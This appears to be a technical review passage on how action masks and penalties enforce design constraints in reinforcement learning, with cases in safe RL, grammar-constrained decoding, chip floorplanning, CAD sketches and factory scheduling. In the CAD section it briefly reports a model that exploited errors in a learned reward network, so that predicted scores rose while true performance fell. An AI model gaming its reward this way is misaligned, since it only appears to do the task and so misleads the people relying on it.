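*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the engineer knows which states can follow each action but not how probable they are. The paper's program estimates the probabilities during training and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. To allow for estimation errors, it normally assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

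They also varied how many steps ahead the shield looks. The table gives the average reward of the finished policies and the share of episodes that reached an unsafe state, for two of the five test environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well that can pull it in.

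| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 125 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 5.21 | 2.7% |

At the crossroads, the agent takes the dangerous road whether the shield looks 6 or 75 steps ahead. A lookahead of 100 steps covers the whole road and eliminates the danger. A mask for a design must also look far enough ahead if an early choice can leave no valid design many steps later.

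In "gravity", longer lookahead also greatly reduces reward. Part of that reduction comes from the uncertain estimates. A shield using the true probabilities led to a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, while the learned shield with 100 steps of lookahead led to only 8.27 at about the same level of safety.

Other methods train a network to recognize the facts about the current state that the mask depends on. Han and colleagues' Sudoku system, for example, reads the board from an image. Such a mask can express any rule written in terms of what the network recognizes, but it still needs lookahead to avoid boards that have no solution.

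### Limits on averages and probabilities

The shields described so far evaluate each action separately and ignore the risks that the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent can take a 4% risk of failure at each of ten steps and could act with perfect safety after any of them. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the risk every time, but an agent that takes it ten times fails with probability $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. Brorholt and colleagues deliberately leave out past risk to keep the calculation manageable. In an aircraft-collision task, their standard shield had a 5% threshold, but the finished policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes. Accumulated risk may not be the only cause, because often no action met the threshold and the shield had to allow the least risky ones.

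Limiting the total risk requires including a risk budget in the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give each state a "safety level", the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. When the agent acts, it also chooses a safety level for each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the states' probabilities, may not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

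In the ten-step example, the agent starts with a level of 5%. If it takes the 4% risk and survives, its new level $q$ must satisfy $0.04 + 0.96\,q \le 0.05$, so $q$ is at most about 1% and the agent can't take another 4% risk. The agent can also divide its level unevenly between possible next states. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a level of 5% can become 10% in the state where taking risks earns more reward and 0% in the other, as long as the agent can get through the other state without risk. When the model of the dangers is correct, the total risk stays within the original limit both during and after training.

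Limits on average cost are also hard to express as masks, because the best policy under such a limit may have to choose at random. For example, if the agent chooses between action $a$, with a reward and a cost of 1, and action $b$, with neither, the best policy under the earlier limit of 30% chooses $a$ 30% of the time. A mask cannot set that share, because it can only forbid $a$, which makes the share 0%, or allow it, which leaves the share to the policy.

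Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use a similar example with a limit of 50% to explain why a classic shield misses the best policy. Their solution restricts the action probabilities as a whole instead of individual actions. The state includes a budget $x$ for the expected future cost. If the policy's probabilities would lead to an expected cost $t$ above $x$, the program mixes in the safest action, whose expected cost is $t_{\min}$, with a weight of

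$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - t_{\min}}.$$

This version of the formula leaves out discounting. Suppose the agent makes a single choice with a budget of 0.3, and its policy picks $a$ with probability 0.8. Then $t = 0.8$, $t_{\min} = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.625$. The program follows the original policy 37.5% of the time and picks $b$ otherwise, so the probability of $a$ falls to $0.375 \times 0.8 = 0.3$.

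PROSH needs no model of the environment, because a network learns to estimate the lowest achievable cost of each action. Errors in these estimates weaken the guarantee. If the estimates are wrong by at most $\Delta$, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. The proof that PROSH can also reach the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments. In tests on six simulated robot tasks, PROSH mostly kept the average cost within the budget, even during training. On some navigation tasks, it earned less reward than methods that exceeded the budget.

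### Actions with several parts

A mask may have all the information it needs and still be unable to express a rule, because of how the program represents actions. An action in the dryer has two parts, a module type and an air temperature. If the previous module's temperature was 124 °C, the temperature rule allows SJR and PP modules at all 11 temperatures (22 combinations), but DEP and SP modules only at 124 °C (2 combinations). So 24 of the 44 combinations are valid.

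Now suppose the program uses one mask for the type and another for the temperature. The agent can then choose any allowed type with any allowed temperature, so the masks cannot allow exactly the 24 valid combinations of the four types and 11 temperatures. If the masks allow DEP or SP, they must forbid every temperature except 124 °C to exclude every invalid combination, which leaves at most four combinations. If they forbid DEP and SP, they can allow every temperature, which leaves 22.

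The larger set lacks two valid combinations, the only ones that include a DEP or SP module. A program that always used this set could never place a DEP module after the first position, so it couldn't meet the minimum of three. With the smaller set, the agent couldn't change the temperature. The program could switch sets between positions, but it would then take part of the design decision away from the agent.

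Chen and colleagues' program masks the combinations directly. Their network has 15 outputs, four for the types and 11 for the temperatures. The program multiplies each type's probability by each temperature's probability, which gives 44 probabilities, and a single mask can leave exactly the 24 valid ones. The number of combinations grows quickly as actions gain parts, and adding a choice of ten fan speeds would raise it to 440. Alternatively, the agent could choose the type first and then choose a temperature under a mask that depends on that type.

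### Continuous actions

If the agent could choose any temperature between 80 and 190 °C, there would be infinitely many actions, so the program could not mask them one by one. It would have to describe the allowed actions as a set, such as a range of temperatures. Stolz and colleagues propose three ways to keep an agent within such a set.

- The ray mask lets the agent choose any action in the full range and then moves that action towards the centre of the allowed set, in proportion to the available space.
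- The generator mask gives the agent a different set of controls, whose every setting corresponds to an allowed action. It requires the allowed set to be a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that can be described by a centre and a number of directions.
- The distributional mask sets the policy's probability to zero outside the allowed set and scales up the rest.

Suppose the allowed range is 100 to 140 °C, with its centre at 120, and the agent chooses 155. Above the centre, the full range extends 70 degrees and the allowed range 20. The choice is 35 degrees above the centre, so the ray mask changes it to

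$$120 + \frac{20}{70} \times 35 = 130.$$

The ray mask also changes choices that were already valid. For example, it changes a choice of 130 to about 123. This does no harm during training, because the agent learns the effect of each choice with the mask in place.

The distributional mask is the most like an ordinary mask, but it requires the most calculation. For sets in several dimensions, there is no simple formula for the new probabilities, so the program has to draw many trial samples for every action. Training also leaves out part of the gradient that is too hard to calculate. In tests on four control tasks, all three masks led to faster learning and higher final rewards than training without a mask.

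All three methods require the allowed set to be convex, meaning the straight line between any two allowed actions contains only allowed actions. A rule such as "below 100 °C or above 150 °C" allows two separate ranges, so its allowed set isn't convex. An engineer can have the mask allow only one of the ranges, which keeps the guarantee but excludes valid designs in the other.

PROSH, which appeared a year later, also handles continuous actions. Its policy outputs two actions and a probability for each, and PROSH adds the safest known action as a third option when needed to stay within the budget. It doesn't need a description of the set of allowed actions, but it limits only the expected cost, so individual actions can still be unsafe.

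### Preferences

A mask can't express a preference between two allowed actions. Suppose an engineer wants a DEP module wherever it uses less than 5 kilojoules per square metre more than the best alternative. A reward can represent this exchange rate directly, by adding 5 for each DEP module. A mask contains only zeros and ones. For any two allowed actions $a$ and $a'$, the ratio of their probabilities is the same with the mask as without it:

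$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = e^{\,l(a) - l(a')}.$$

Applying the mask during training changes the logits the agent learns, but the reward still determines which allowed action the agent comes to favor.

To turn the preference into a rule, the engineer would have to work out where a DEP module takes less than 5 kilojoules and forbid everything else in those positions. The energy a DEP module takes depends on all the modules that follow it, so the engineer would first have to solve the problem the agent is supposed to solve.

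Chen and colleagues note that the part of their program that applies masks can also raise the logits of desired actions. For example, adding 2 to the logit of a DEP module multiplies its probability relative to every other action by about 7.4. But logits don't measure energy, so the engineer can't choose an increase equivalent to 5 kilojoules. Raising the logits also doesn't guarantee that the row will contain any DEP modules.

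### What each type of constraint requires

| Constraint | What a mask needs | Can a penalty encode it? |
|---|---|---|
| A solid plate in position 1 | The current position | Yes |
| At most six SJR modules | The number so far | Yes, if the state includes the number |
| No S after a D | Whether there has been a D | Yes, if the state includes this |
| DEP and SP modules keep the previous temperature | The previous temperature, and one mask for both parts of the action | Yes, if the state includes the temperature |
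| At least three DEP modules in a full row | The number so far and the positions left | Yes, if the state includes the number |
| At least three DEP modules in a row that may end early | The same, plus a simulator and lookahead | Yes, if the state includes the number |
| The paper must be dry at the end | A simulator and lookahead | Yes |
| A continuous setting must stay within a range | A convex set of allowed values | Yes |
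| The total risk of failure must stay below 1% | A model of the risks and a budget in the state | Not always with a fixed weight |
| At most 30% of machines use a part, on average | A budget, and control over probabilities instead of a list | Not with a fixed weight |
| No risk of violation at any price, where chance affects the outcome | A model of every possible outcome | Only with an infinite penalty |
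| DEP modules are preferable if they cost little extra energy | A mask can't express this | Yes |

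## What happens when a constraint changes after training?

Masks and penalties can both encode most design constraints if the engineer knows them before training, but they differ much more when a constraint changes afterwards. A new penalty has no effect until the agent trains again. An engineer can edit a mask in minutes, and every later design will obey the new rule, but those designs may be much worse than necessary because the policy learned without that rule.

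### Changing a penalty

Suppose the four-slot agent was trained with a penalty for using more than two S modules and learned to build SSPP, which saves 10 units. If the limit rises to three, the best design becomes SSSP, which saves 11, but the agent keeps building SSPP. If the limit falls to one, the best design becomes SPPP, which saves 9, but the agent still builds SSPP and now breaks the limit.

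Editing the penalty changes neither result until training resumes, and even then a looser limit can be harder to learn than a tighter one. When the limit falls to one, the agent immediately starts losing reward on the designs it usually builds. When the limit rises to three, SSPP still scores 10, so the agent gets no sign of the change until it places a third S. The old penalty may have made that very rare. The dryer agent built about 42,000 full rows per day of training. At that speed, an agent that exceeded its old limit in one row out of a million would do so about once every 24 days. The engineer would probably have to make the agent act more randomly for a while.

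### The cost of retraining

Training the dryer agent took 20 days, even with 30 copies of the simulator running in parallel. Chen and colleagues attribute the long training time to the simulator's physics calculations, which run on the processor, so a faster graphics card would probably not help much.

Training a separate policy for every possible set of limits would take more than nine years on one PC, because the SJR limit and the DEP minimum can each be any whole number from 0 to 12, which gives 169 combinations. Chen and colleagues call training an agent for every combination of constraints infeasible.

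A single change might need much less than 20 days, however. The dryer agent's average reward levelled off after about five million of its ten million steps, and an engineer can fine-tune the old network instead of starting again. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) argue that a limited amount of fine-tuning can restore performance after requirements change. But their position paper contains no experiments, and they list the speed of recovery as an open problem. They propose measuring it with recovery curves, which plot performance against the amount of fine-tuning.

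Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has nothing to do with the new requirement, because it adjusts weights that the network uses in many states. Khandelwal and colleagues object that this makes it hard to trace a change in behavior to the requirement that was supposed to cause it. Engineers would have to recheck the whole policy, including whether it still meets the constraints that stayed the same.

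### Tightening a mask

Khandelwal and colleagues therefore want to keep hard constraints outside the network, in rules that people can read and edit, and to enforce them with a mask. An edit then takes effect at the agent's next decision. They accept that the policy may choose badly if the new mask removes many of its options, because the agent may have little experience with the remaining ones.

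In the four-slot example, masks handle changes to the S limit well. The table compares two agents. The first trained with a penalty for using more than two S modules. The second trained without constraints, learned SSSS, and now has a mask. The table assumes that the second agent picks P when the mask blocks S.

| New requirement | Best design | Trained with the old penalty | Trained without constraints, then masked |
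|---|---|---|---|
| At most three S | SSSP (11) | SSPP (10) | SSSP (11) |
| At most one S | SPPP (9) | SSPP (breaks the limit) | SPPP (9) |
| At most two S and at least two D | DDSS (8) | SSPP (has no D) | SSDD (6) |

Training doesn't guarantee the assumption about the next choice, because an agent earns the most reward by always taking the best action, however it ranks the others. If the policy ranked D above P, a limit of two S modules would lead to SSDD instead of SSPP, and the design would save 6 units instead of 10. A bonus for acting randomly helps because it makes the policy rank the remaining actions too.

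In the master's thesis *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, Grams (2023) tested how well agents cope with restrictions that were absent from training. The agents learned to cross an empty square map to a goal, choosing a direction at each step. Grams then placed obstacles on the map and ruled out the directions that led into them. The agents couldn't observe the obstacles, so they depended entirely on the program that restricted their choices.

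One agent chose among nine fixed directions, with the blocked ones masked. It reached the goal in every test with one obstacle and in 97.5% of tests with 14. With 14 obstacles, every other method failed in more than half of the tests, including those that replaced a blocked direction with the nearest open one or a random open one. Agents that had only a penalty for collisions did worst, unsurprisingly, since they had no experience of obstacles and no program to steer them away.

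The successful agent used DQN, in which a network estimates the future reward of every action and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. When a mask removes the best direction, the network already has estimates for the others. This may explain why the mask worked so well, but the thesis doesn't show that DQN is better for this purpose than PPO, the method behind the dryer agent. Grams mistakenly trained the PPO agent, which had the same kind of mask, using settings meant for another method, and it missed the goal in a third of tests even on the empty map.

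The task also suited masks. Grams left gaps between the obstacles to avoid dead ends, and detours added few steps. The DQN agent needed about 19 steps on the empty map and between 21 and 22 with 14 obstacles.

Results for the dryer are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues masked the options that broke the temperature rule and took the most probable remaining option at each position. At five of the 11 belt speeds they tested, the simulation failed because the paper reached boiling point or became far too dry. At the other six, the rows used an average of 13.1 kilojoules per square metre more than the baseline. The mask may not have caused these results. The agent's average reward was already below zero during training without the rule, and Chen and colleagues give no results for the same test without the mask.

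### Required modules in the wrong slots

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. To require at least two D modules, the engineer adds the lookahead mask that counts empty slots and missing modules. The policy chooses S in slots 1 and 2, where the mask still allows every type. That leaves two slots and two missing D modules, so the mask forces a D into each slot. SSDD meets the requirement but saves only 6 units, whereas DDSS saves 8.

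The policy's training didn't teach it to place the D modules early. It learned that an S saves more than a D in every slot, which was correct during training. The new requirement changes the comparison because a D in slot 1 now allows an S later. The mask guarantees the number of D modules, but it doesn't give the policy this information.

Retraining with the mask in place could find DDSS in two small steps. First, the agent tries a D in slot 1. It then needs only one more D, so it can place an S in slots 2 and 3 before the mask forces a D into slot 4. The result, DSSD, saves 7 units, more than SSDD, so training makes a D in slot 1 more probable. The second step is to try a D in slot 2 as well, which leads to DDSS.

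With a penalty instead of the mask, the same improvement is harder to find. Suppose each missing D lowers the score by 4 units and the agent has reached SSDD. Changing any single module lowers its score. For example, putting a D in slot 1 gives DSDD, which saves 4 units in total, and putting an S in slot 3 gives SSSD, which saves 9 in total but loses 4 for the missing D. To improve, the agent has to change two modules at once. Fine-tuning may therefore work better with the new mask in place than with a new penalty, though a four-slot example can't show how often this happens in practice.

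Limits can also lead to poor placement. Suppose each S module saved 4 units instead of 3 in slots 3 and 4. With a limit of two S modules, the masked policy would still use both immediately and save 10 units with SSPP, while PPSS would save 12.

### Why masks distort the choice of design

Masks place probability poorly because they correct it one step at a time. Suppose an agent makes two choices, and the first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The policy puts only 1% of its probability on valid second choices after A, but 90% after B.

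A lookahead mask allows both A and B, since each can lead to a valid result. The agent therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to make one of the rare valid second choices. But suppose the engineer instead let the agent act without a mask and kept only the valid results. The agent would produce a valid result starting with A with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and one starting with B with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Among the valid results, the share starting with A would be

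$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.09} \approx 9\%.$$

More generally, let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions at step $t$. The mask divides the probability of each allowed action by $Z_t$, so a complete design with the choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$ gets the probability

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{Z_t}.$$

Masking changes the relative probabilities of valid designs because, in practice, the product of the $Z_t$ differs between them. It raises the probability most for designs where the policy gave the least probability to allowed actions. In the example, $Z_2$ is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so the mask multiplies the probability of a valid result by 100 if it starts with A, but only by about 1.1 if it starts with B.

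The effect in the four-slot example is just as large. Suppose the policy's logits equal the savings in each slot, so that the agent chooses S in slot 1 67% of the time and D 9% of the time. With the lookahead mask for two D modules, the agent builds SSDD 44% of the time and DDSS 0.4% of the time. Among the valid designs it would build without a mask, 20% are DDSS and 2.7% are SSDD. The policy's probabilities therefore favor DDSS, the better placement, but the masked agent rarely builds it because the mask allows S in the first two slots and then allows only D in the last two.

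Keeping only the valid designs would fix this, but it can be very slow. The policy just described builds a valid design about once in 49 attempts, and a policy that almost never chooses D would need far more attempts per valid design.

A program could get the same result directly by multiplying each action's probability by the chance that the policy, on its own, would go on to complete a valid design. In the A and B example, these products are 0.009 and 0.09, so A again gets 9% of the total. For a long design, the program would have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of continuations. Chen and colleagues use a search instead.

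Even exact conditioning helps only if the policy's probabilities reflect how good the designs are. If training has made D extremely unlikely in every slot, the small differences that favor slots 1 and 2 may be accidental.

### The same problem in language models

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Programmers often need the text to follow a formal grammar, such as a programming language's syntax, so they mask every token that would make a valid text impossible. This is the same operation as a lookahead mask on a design, and it causes the same distortion.

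*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses strings of five binary digits to illustrate how a mask can distort a model's probabilities. A string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros, while one that starts with 1 may continue in any way. The valid strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model assigns all strings the same probability before masking. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17. But with the mask, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings has a probability of only 1/32.

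*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the correct result as one that preserves the model's relative probabilities for complete valid texts. If the model gives one valid text twice the probability of another, the first should still be twice as probable once the program enforces the grammar. An ordinary mask preserves these ratios between the allowed tokens at a single step, but generally not between complete texts.

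Researchers have tried to correct the distortion with and without further training. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with "grammar-aligned decoding", which approaches the correct probabilities in the limit. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place. The masked model receives a reward for each complete text it writes, and an extra term in the training objective discourages it from moving too far from the original model. This is close to retraining the four-slot agent under its new mask, and it also requires more training when the rules change.

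The distortion matters to a programmer, who usually wants to keep the language model's probabilities as far as the grammar allows. An engineer wants the design with the highest reward and uses the policy's probabilities only to help find it. If they are a poor guide, restoring them exactly may not produce a better dryer.

### Loosening a mask

Loosening a constraint is easy if the agent trained without it. When the limit on S modules rises from two to three, the mask stops blocking the third S, and the unconstrained policy goes back to its original choice in that slot.

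An agent that trained under the limit of two has never placed a third S, so it hasn't learned what one is worth. After the engineer loosens the mask, the agent may ignore the new option even when it is better, or choose it when it is worse. The designs still meet the looser limit, so the change can affect only their quality.

An engineer who expects constraints to change therefore has a reason to train with as few as possible. Chen and colleagues did this with the dryer. Their simulation lets each module have its own air temperature, which the real machine can't yet supply, and they intended to add constraints later as needed. But a policy trained this way doesn't plan for any of the constraints added later.

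In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) removed masks from agents that had trained with them on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. An agent scores a point for each step, up to 500. The masks were based on the agents' own habits. If an agent had pushed the same way at least eight times, and at least 70% of the time, in some type of situation, the mask forbade the other direction there. Both directions are always valid in CartPole, so removing the masks only gave the agents more valid actions to choose from.

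The agents scored 271.6 on average with the mask and 225.1 without it. Agents that had trained without a mask scored 327.0. Removing the mask lowered the scores of five of the eight agents and raised the scores of the other three. One agent's score fell from 403 to 121, while another's rose from 96 to 486. With only eight agents and such large differences between them, the 46-point drop in the average is weak evidence that removing the mask usually does harm.

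Liu's explanation for the damage from masked training is more convincing. CartPole has only two actions, so masking one gives the other a probability of exactly 1. The choice no longer depends on the network, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from that step. This happened in 37% to 74% of training steps, depending on the agent. The same happens in a design whenever a mask leaves only one option. When the lookahead mask forces a D into slots 3 and 4, the network doesn't learn to choose D there, and if the engineer later removes the mask, the agent may immediately choose S again.

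### Removing a mask while the rule still applies

Sometimes the constraint stays the same but the mask is no longer available, for example because the program that calculates it works only in the simulator. The agent then has to obey the constraint without the mask.

Huang and Ontañón tested this by running their masked μRTS agents without the mask on the same maps.

| Map | Return with the mask | Return after removal | Invalid squares chosen per game after removal |
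|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents lost between a sixth and more than half of their return, with the greatest losses on the two largest maps. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than the agents trained with penalties. Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents can keep some useful behavior after losing their mask. That seems right for this game, where an invalid choice mainly wastes a turn. On the largest map, the agent wasted about three quarters of its 200 steps but still earned 17 points.

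But the agents had clearly not learned the rule, and that would be a much greater problem for a design. If an agent without its mask had only a 5% chance of choosing a forbidden module at each of the dryer's 12 positions, independently of its other choices, about 46% of full rows would break the rule.

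## How do real design problems divide constraints between the two?

Published systems often use a mask and a penalty together. Most follow the practice that Reboul and colleagues describe, masking actions that a program can tell in advance would break a rule and penalizing other violations, usually because those depend on later actions or on chance. But some designers use both methods for the same rule, and in at least one project masking made learning worse.

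### Chip floorplanning

A floorplan sets the position and shape of every functional block on a chip, such as a memory block. *RulePlanner* deals with three-dimensional chips, whose blocks lie on stacked layers. Its agent places the blocks one at a time on a 128 × 128 grid on each layer. At each step, it chooses a position for the current block and a width-to-height ratio for the next one. It should keep the wiring short while following seven rules, which the table condenses into five rows.

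| Rule | What the program forbids | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Some blocks must touch a given terminal (a connection point) on the chip's edge | Positions away from the terminal | Distance to the terminal |
| Some blocks must share an edge | Positions where they don't touch | Length of the shared edge |
| Some blocks on different layers must lie above one another | Positions where they overlap by less than 10% of the smaller block's area | Size of the overlap between layers |
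| Blocks may not overlap on the same layer or leave the chip, and some have fixed places | Positions that break these rules | Overlap on the same layer |
| Width-to-height ratios must lie between 1/2 and 2 | Ratios outside the range, which it moves to the nearest limit | Nothing |

The program builds the mask from matrices. For the terminal rule, it calculates how far the current block would be from its terminal at each of the 16,384 positions, then marks positions at distance zero with a 1 and all others with a 0. It does the same for the other position rules and multiplies the results, so a single 0 forbids a position. The network also takes the original distances and lengths as input, and the reward uses them too.

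A reward for something that the mask already enforces looks redundant, but the two set different standards. Blocks that touch along a tiny stretch of edge satisfy the mask. When *RulePlanner* counts violations, however, the shared edge must be at least half as long as the shorter of the two edges. Similarly, the mask requires an overlap of 10% between layers and the count requires 50%. The mask therefore guarantees a minimum, and the reward gives the agent a reason to exceed it. (Taken literally, the published threshold for touching is a shared edge of at least zero, which would forbid nothing. The program presumably requires more than zero.)

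The next table gives the total number of blocks that met each rule across eight test circuits with 10 to 300 blocks. Each of the three rules comes from a separate task.

| System | Touches its terminal | Shares an edge | Aligned between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPlace (2021) | 2 of 52 | 8 of 104 | 12 of 270 |
| MaskPlace (2022) | 9 of 52 | 26 of 104 | 28 of 270 |
| FlexPlanner (2024) | 7 of 52 | 20 of 104 | 222 of 270 |
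| *RulePlanner* | 52 of 52 | 104 of 104 | 270 of 270 |

The older systems each handled fewer rules. GraphPlace gives its agent one reward at the end, for short wiring and little overlap. MaskPlace concentrates on preventing overlap, and FlexPlanner adds a matrix for alignment between layers. For the comparison, the researchers added reward terms for the rules each system lacked. These terms achieved little, whereas FlexPlanner did fairly well on alignment, the only one of the three rules for which it already had a matrix. That suggests penalties alone are too weak here, but the systems also differ in their networks and training.

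A test within a single system is more informative. The researchers kept the reward and removed the matrices from the mask, from the network's input, or from both. The table gives distances as fractions of the chip's side and edge lengths as fractions of an average block's side.

| Use of the rule's matrix | Distance to terminal | Length of shared edge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor mask | 0.145 | 0.057 |
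| Input only | 0.058 | 0.153 |
| Mask only | 0.045 | 0.143 |
| Input and mask | 0.000 | 0.169 |

With the reward alone, blocks ended up about 19 grid positions from their terminals on average. Giving the network the matrix as input helped about as much as the mask did. So a penalty may be weak partly because the network's input doesn't make clear what the penalty depends on, as with the dryer's missing module counts.

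The third row is odd because a mask that allows only distance zero should produce a distance of zero. One possible explanation is that earlier blocks can fill all the space next to the terminal, so the mask forbids every position. The program forbids a position by subtracting $10^8$ from its logit, so every logit then falls by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the mask has no effect and the agent still places the block somewhere. A network that receives the distances as input can at least choose a nearby position, or learn to avoid the situation.

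The researchers trained a policy on a circuit of 100 blocks and used it on seven other circuits without further training. Every block that needed a terminal still touched it, as one would hope with a mask that is recalculated for each circuit. But these results come from the best of several layouts, chosen from those without overlap. This filtering also suggests that the mask did not always prevent overlap.

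Obeying the rules can also lengthen the wiring. In the task with the terminal rule, the wiring on six of the eight circuits was 12% to 22% longer than with a conventional optimizer that mainly minimizes wiring and overlap and largely ignores the other rules. The researchers consider this a sensible tradeoff because a chip that breaks the rules may not work.

They would also add temperature to the input and the reward, but not to the mask. The heat at any point depends on the power of all the blocks around it, and they want to minimize the peak rather than keep each block below a limit, so no single position is forbidden. They haven't tested this yet.

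### Engineering sketches

In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025), Casey, Zhang and colleagues at the software company Autodesk studied a problem where a mask is much harder to write. In computer-aided design (CAD), an engineer draws a flat sketch of points, lines and arcs, then adds geometric relations, such as two lines being parallel, and dimensions, such as a length. If the engineer later changes one dimension, a program called a constraint solver moves everything else to fit. The researchers trained a model to write the relations and dimensions for a given drawing.

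Engineers call these relations constraints, but here they are the design itself, and the design constraints are four requirements on the finished list:

- It must fix the position of every point and curve.
- It may not contain more relations than the drawing has freedom to absorb, which engineers call over-constraining.
- The solver must be able to satisfy it.
- Solving it may not visibly distort the drawing.

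The first is a positive constraint and the others are negative. All four depend on how the relations interact, so the researchers check them with a commercial solver, which usually takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per sketch. They put all four into the reward. A valid list earns the share of curves it fixes plus the share of points it fixes, minus 0.25 if the drawing is distorted. An over-constrained or unsolvable list scores −1. The solver also adds the relations one at a time, and training penalizes the ones that cause problems.

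The table shows results for the original model, the same model after further training on good examples, and three reinforcement learning algorithms that started from the further-trained model. All figures are percentages of sketches.

| Model | Fully fixed | Over-constrained | Unsolvable | Undistorted | All four met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| Good examples | 34.2 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 92.5 | 33.3 |
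| ReMax | 79.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 75.8 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 91.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 88.3 | 81.5 |
| RLOO | 93.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 89.2 | 83.6 |

The penalties worked well, but about one sketch in six still fails at least one requirement under RLOO, the best algorithm. An engineer can use the solver to reject a bad list and ask for another, but this helps little because the trained model tends to repeat itself. Allowing eight attempts per sketch raises the success rate only from 83.6% to 85.0%.

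Distortion became more common during reinforcement learning, and the small penalty may be one reason. If the shares of curves and points fixed each count from 0 to 1 in the reward, a list that fixes everything but distorts the drawing scores $1 + 1 - 0.25 = 1.75$. An undistorted list scores higher only if the two shares average more than 87.5%. So when the model can't fix everything without distorting the drawing, it often earns more reward by accepting the distortion.

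Casey and colleagues also describe three attempts that failed. In the first, they replaced the solver with a network that predicted the solver's result, and trained the model with PPO. The predicted score rose steadily while the true share of fixed curves fell, because the model had learned to exploit the network's errors.

In the second attempt, PPO received its reward from the real solver once the list was complete. Most lists scored poorly, and training collapsed. Casey and colleagues blame the sparsity of high rewards, but RLOO and GRPO learned successfully from the same solver. They treat a whole list as one action and compare it with seven others for the same sketch, so the model can learn which of several poor lists is the least bad. They also had the penalties for individual relations. Sparse rewards were therefore a problem for PPO in this set-up, but they don't rule out solver-based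 penalties.

The third attempt was a mask that set the logits of certain "invalid" actions so low that the model could not choose them. In Casey and colleagues' tests, the mask made learning worse for all the reinforcement learning algorithms. This evidence is limited because they give no figures and don't list the actions they masked.

Their three explanations, which they call theoretical, are conjectures. The first is that the mask restricted exploration too much. This would make sense if the mask also blocked some useful relations, but nobody can check that without knowing what it contained. The second is that the model lost useful negative feedback because it never made blatant mistakes. This is possible, but their own game agents learned very well without that feedback. The third is that a mask that changes from step to step complicates the decision process. This is the least convincing,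 because Huang and Ontañón's proof covers masks that change with the state.

The mask may have had little to offer because the sketch model had already learned from good examples. Only about a fifth of its lists were over-constrained or unsolvable before reinforcement learning began, whereas the untrained agents in μRTS mostly picked invalid squares. This would explain a small benefit, but not actual harm.

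### Vehicles on a factory floor

Scheduling problems have the same mixture of constraints, although they produce a plan instead of an object. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Material Handling*, trained an agent to assign transport jobs to driverless vehicles in a simulated factory, with the aim of finishing all the jobs as soon as possible. New jobs arrive without warning, and vehicles sometimes break down. For each assignment, the agent chooses a vehicle and one of four standard rules for picking the next job, such as the job with the earliest due date.

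In one factory, the agent may assign jobs only to idle vehicles, and the average delay per job may not exceed 50 time units. The program tracks which vehicles are idle at every moment, so a mask can remove the busy ones from the agent's choices. An earlier method made the agent choose again after an invalid choice. It never finished in this factory, because a policy that always takes its highest-ranked action picks the same busy vehicle each time.

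The delay depends on jobs that may not have arrived yet, so no program can determine in advance which assignment will break the limit. Hu and colleagues control the delay with a Lagrange multiplier, using the RCPO algorithm. The agent receives the reward and the delay only after all the jobs are finished. The table gives the share of trials that met the delay limit, for eight problems used in training and eight new ones. The combined method is built on SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

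| Method | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and adjusted multiplier | 75% | 74% |
| Mask and fixed multiplier (SAC) | 58% | 58% |
| Mask, no penalty for delay (SAC) | 62% | 62% |
| Always the earliest due date | 86% | 73% |

The adjusted multiplier clearly helped, but a fixed one was no better than none. A multiplier controls only the average delay. With the adjusted one, that average was below 50 on 14 of the 16 problems, but a quarter of the trials still broke the limit. The simple due-date rule kept to the limit at least as often overall, but took about 4% longer to finish the jobs. Every learning agent in the experiment had the mask, so the results don't show how much the mask contributed.

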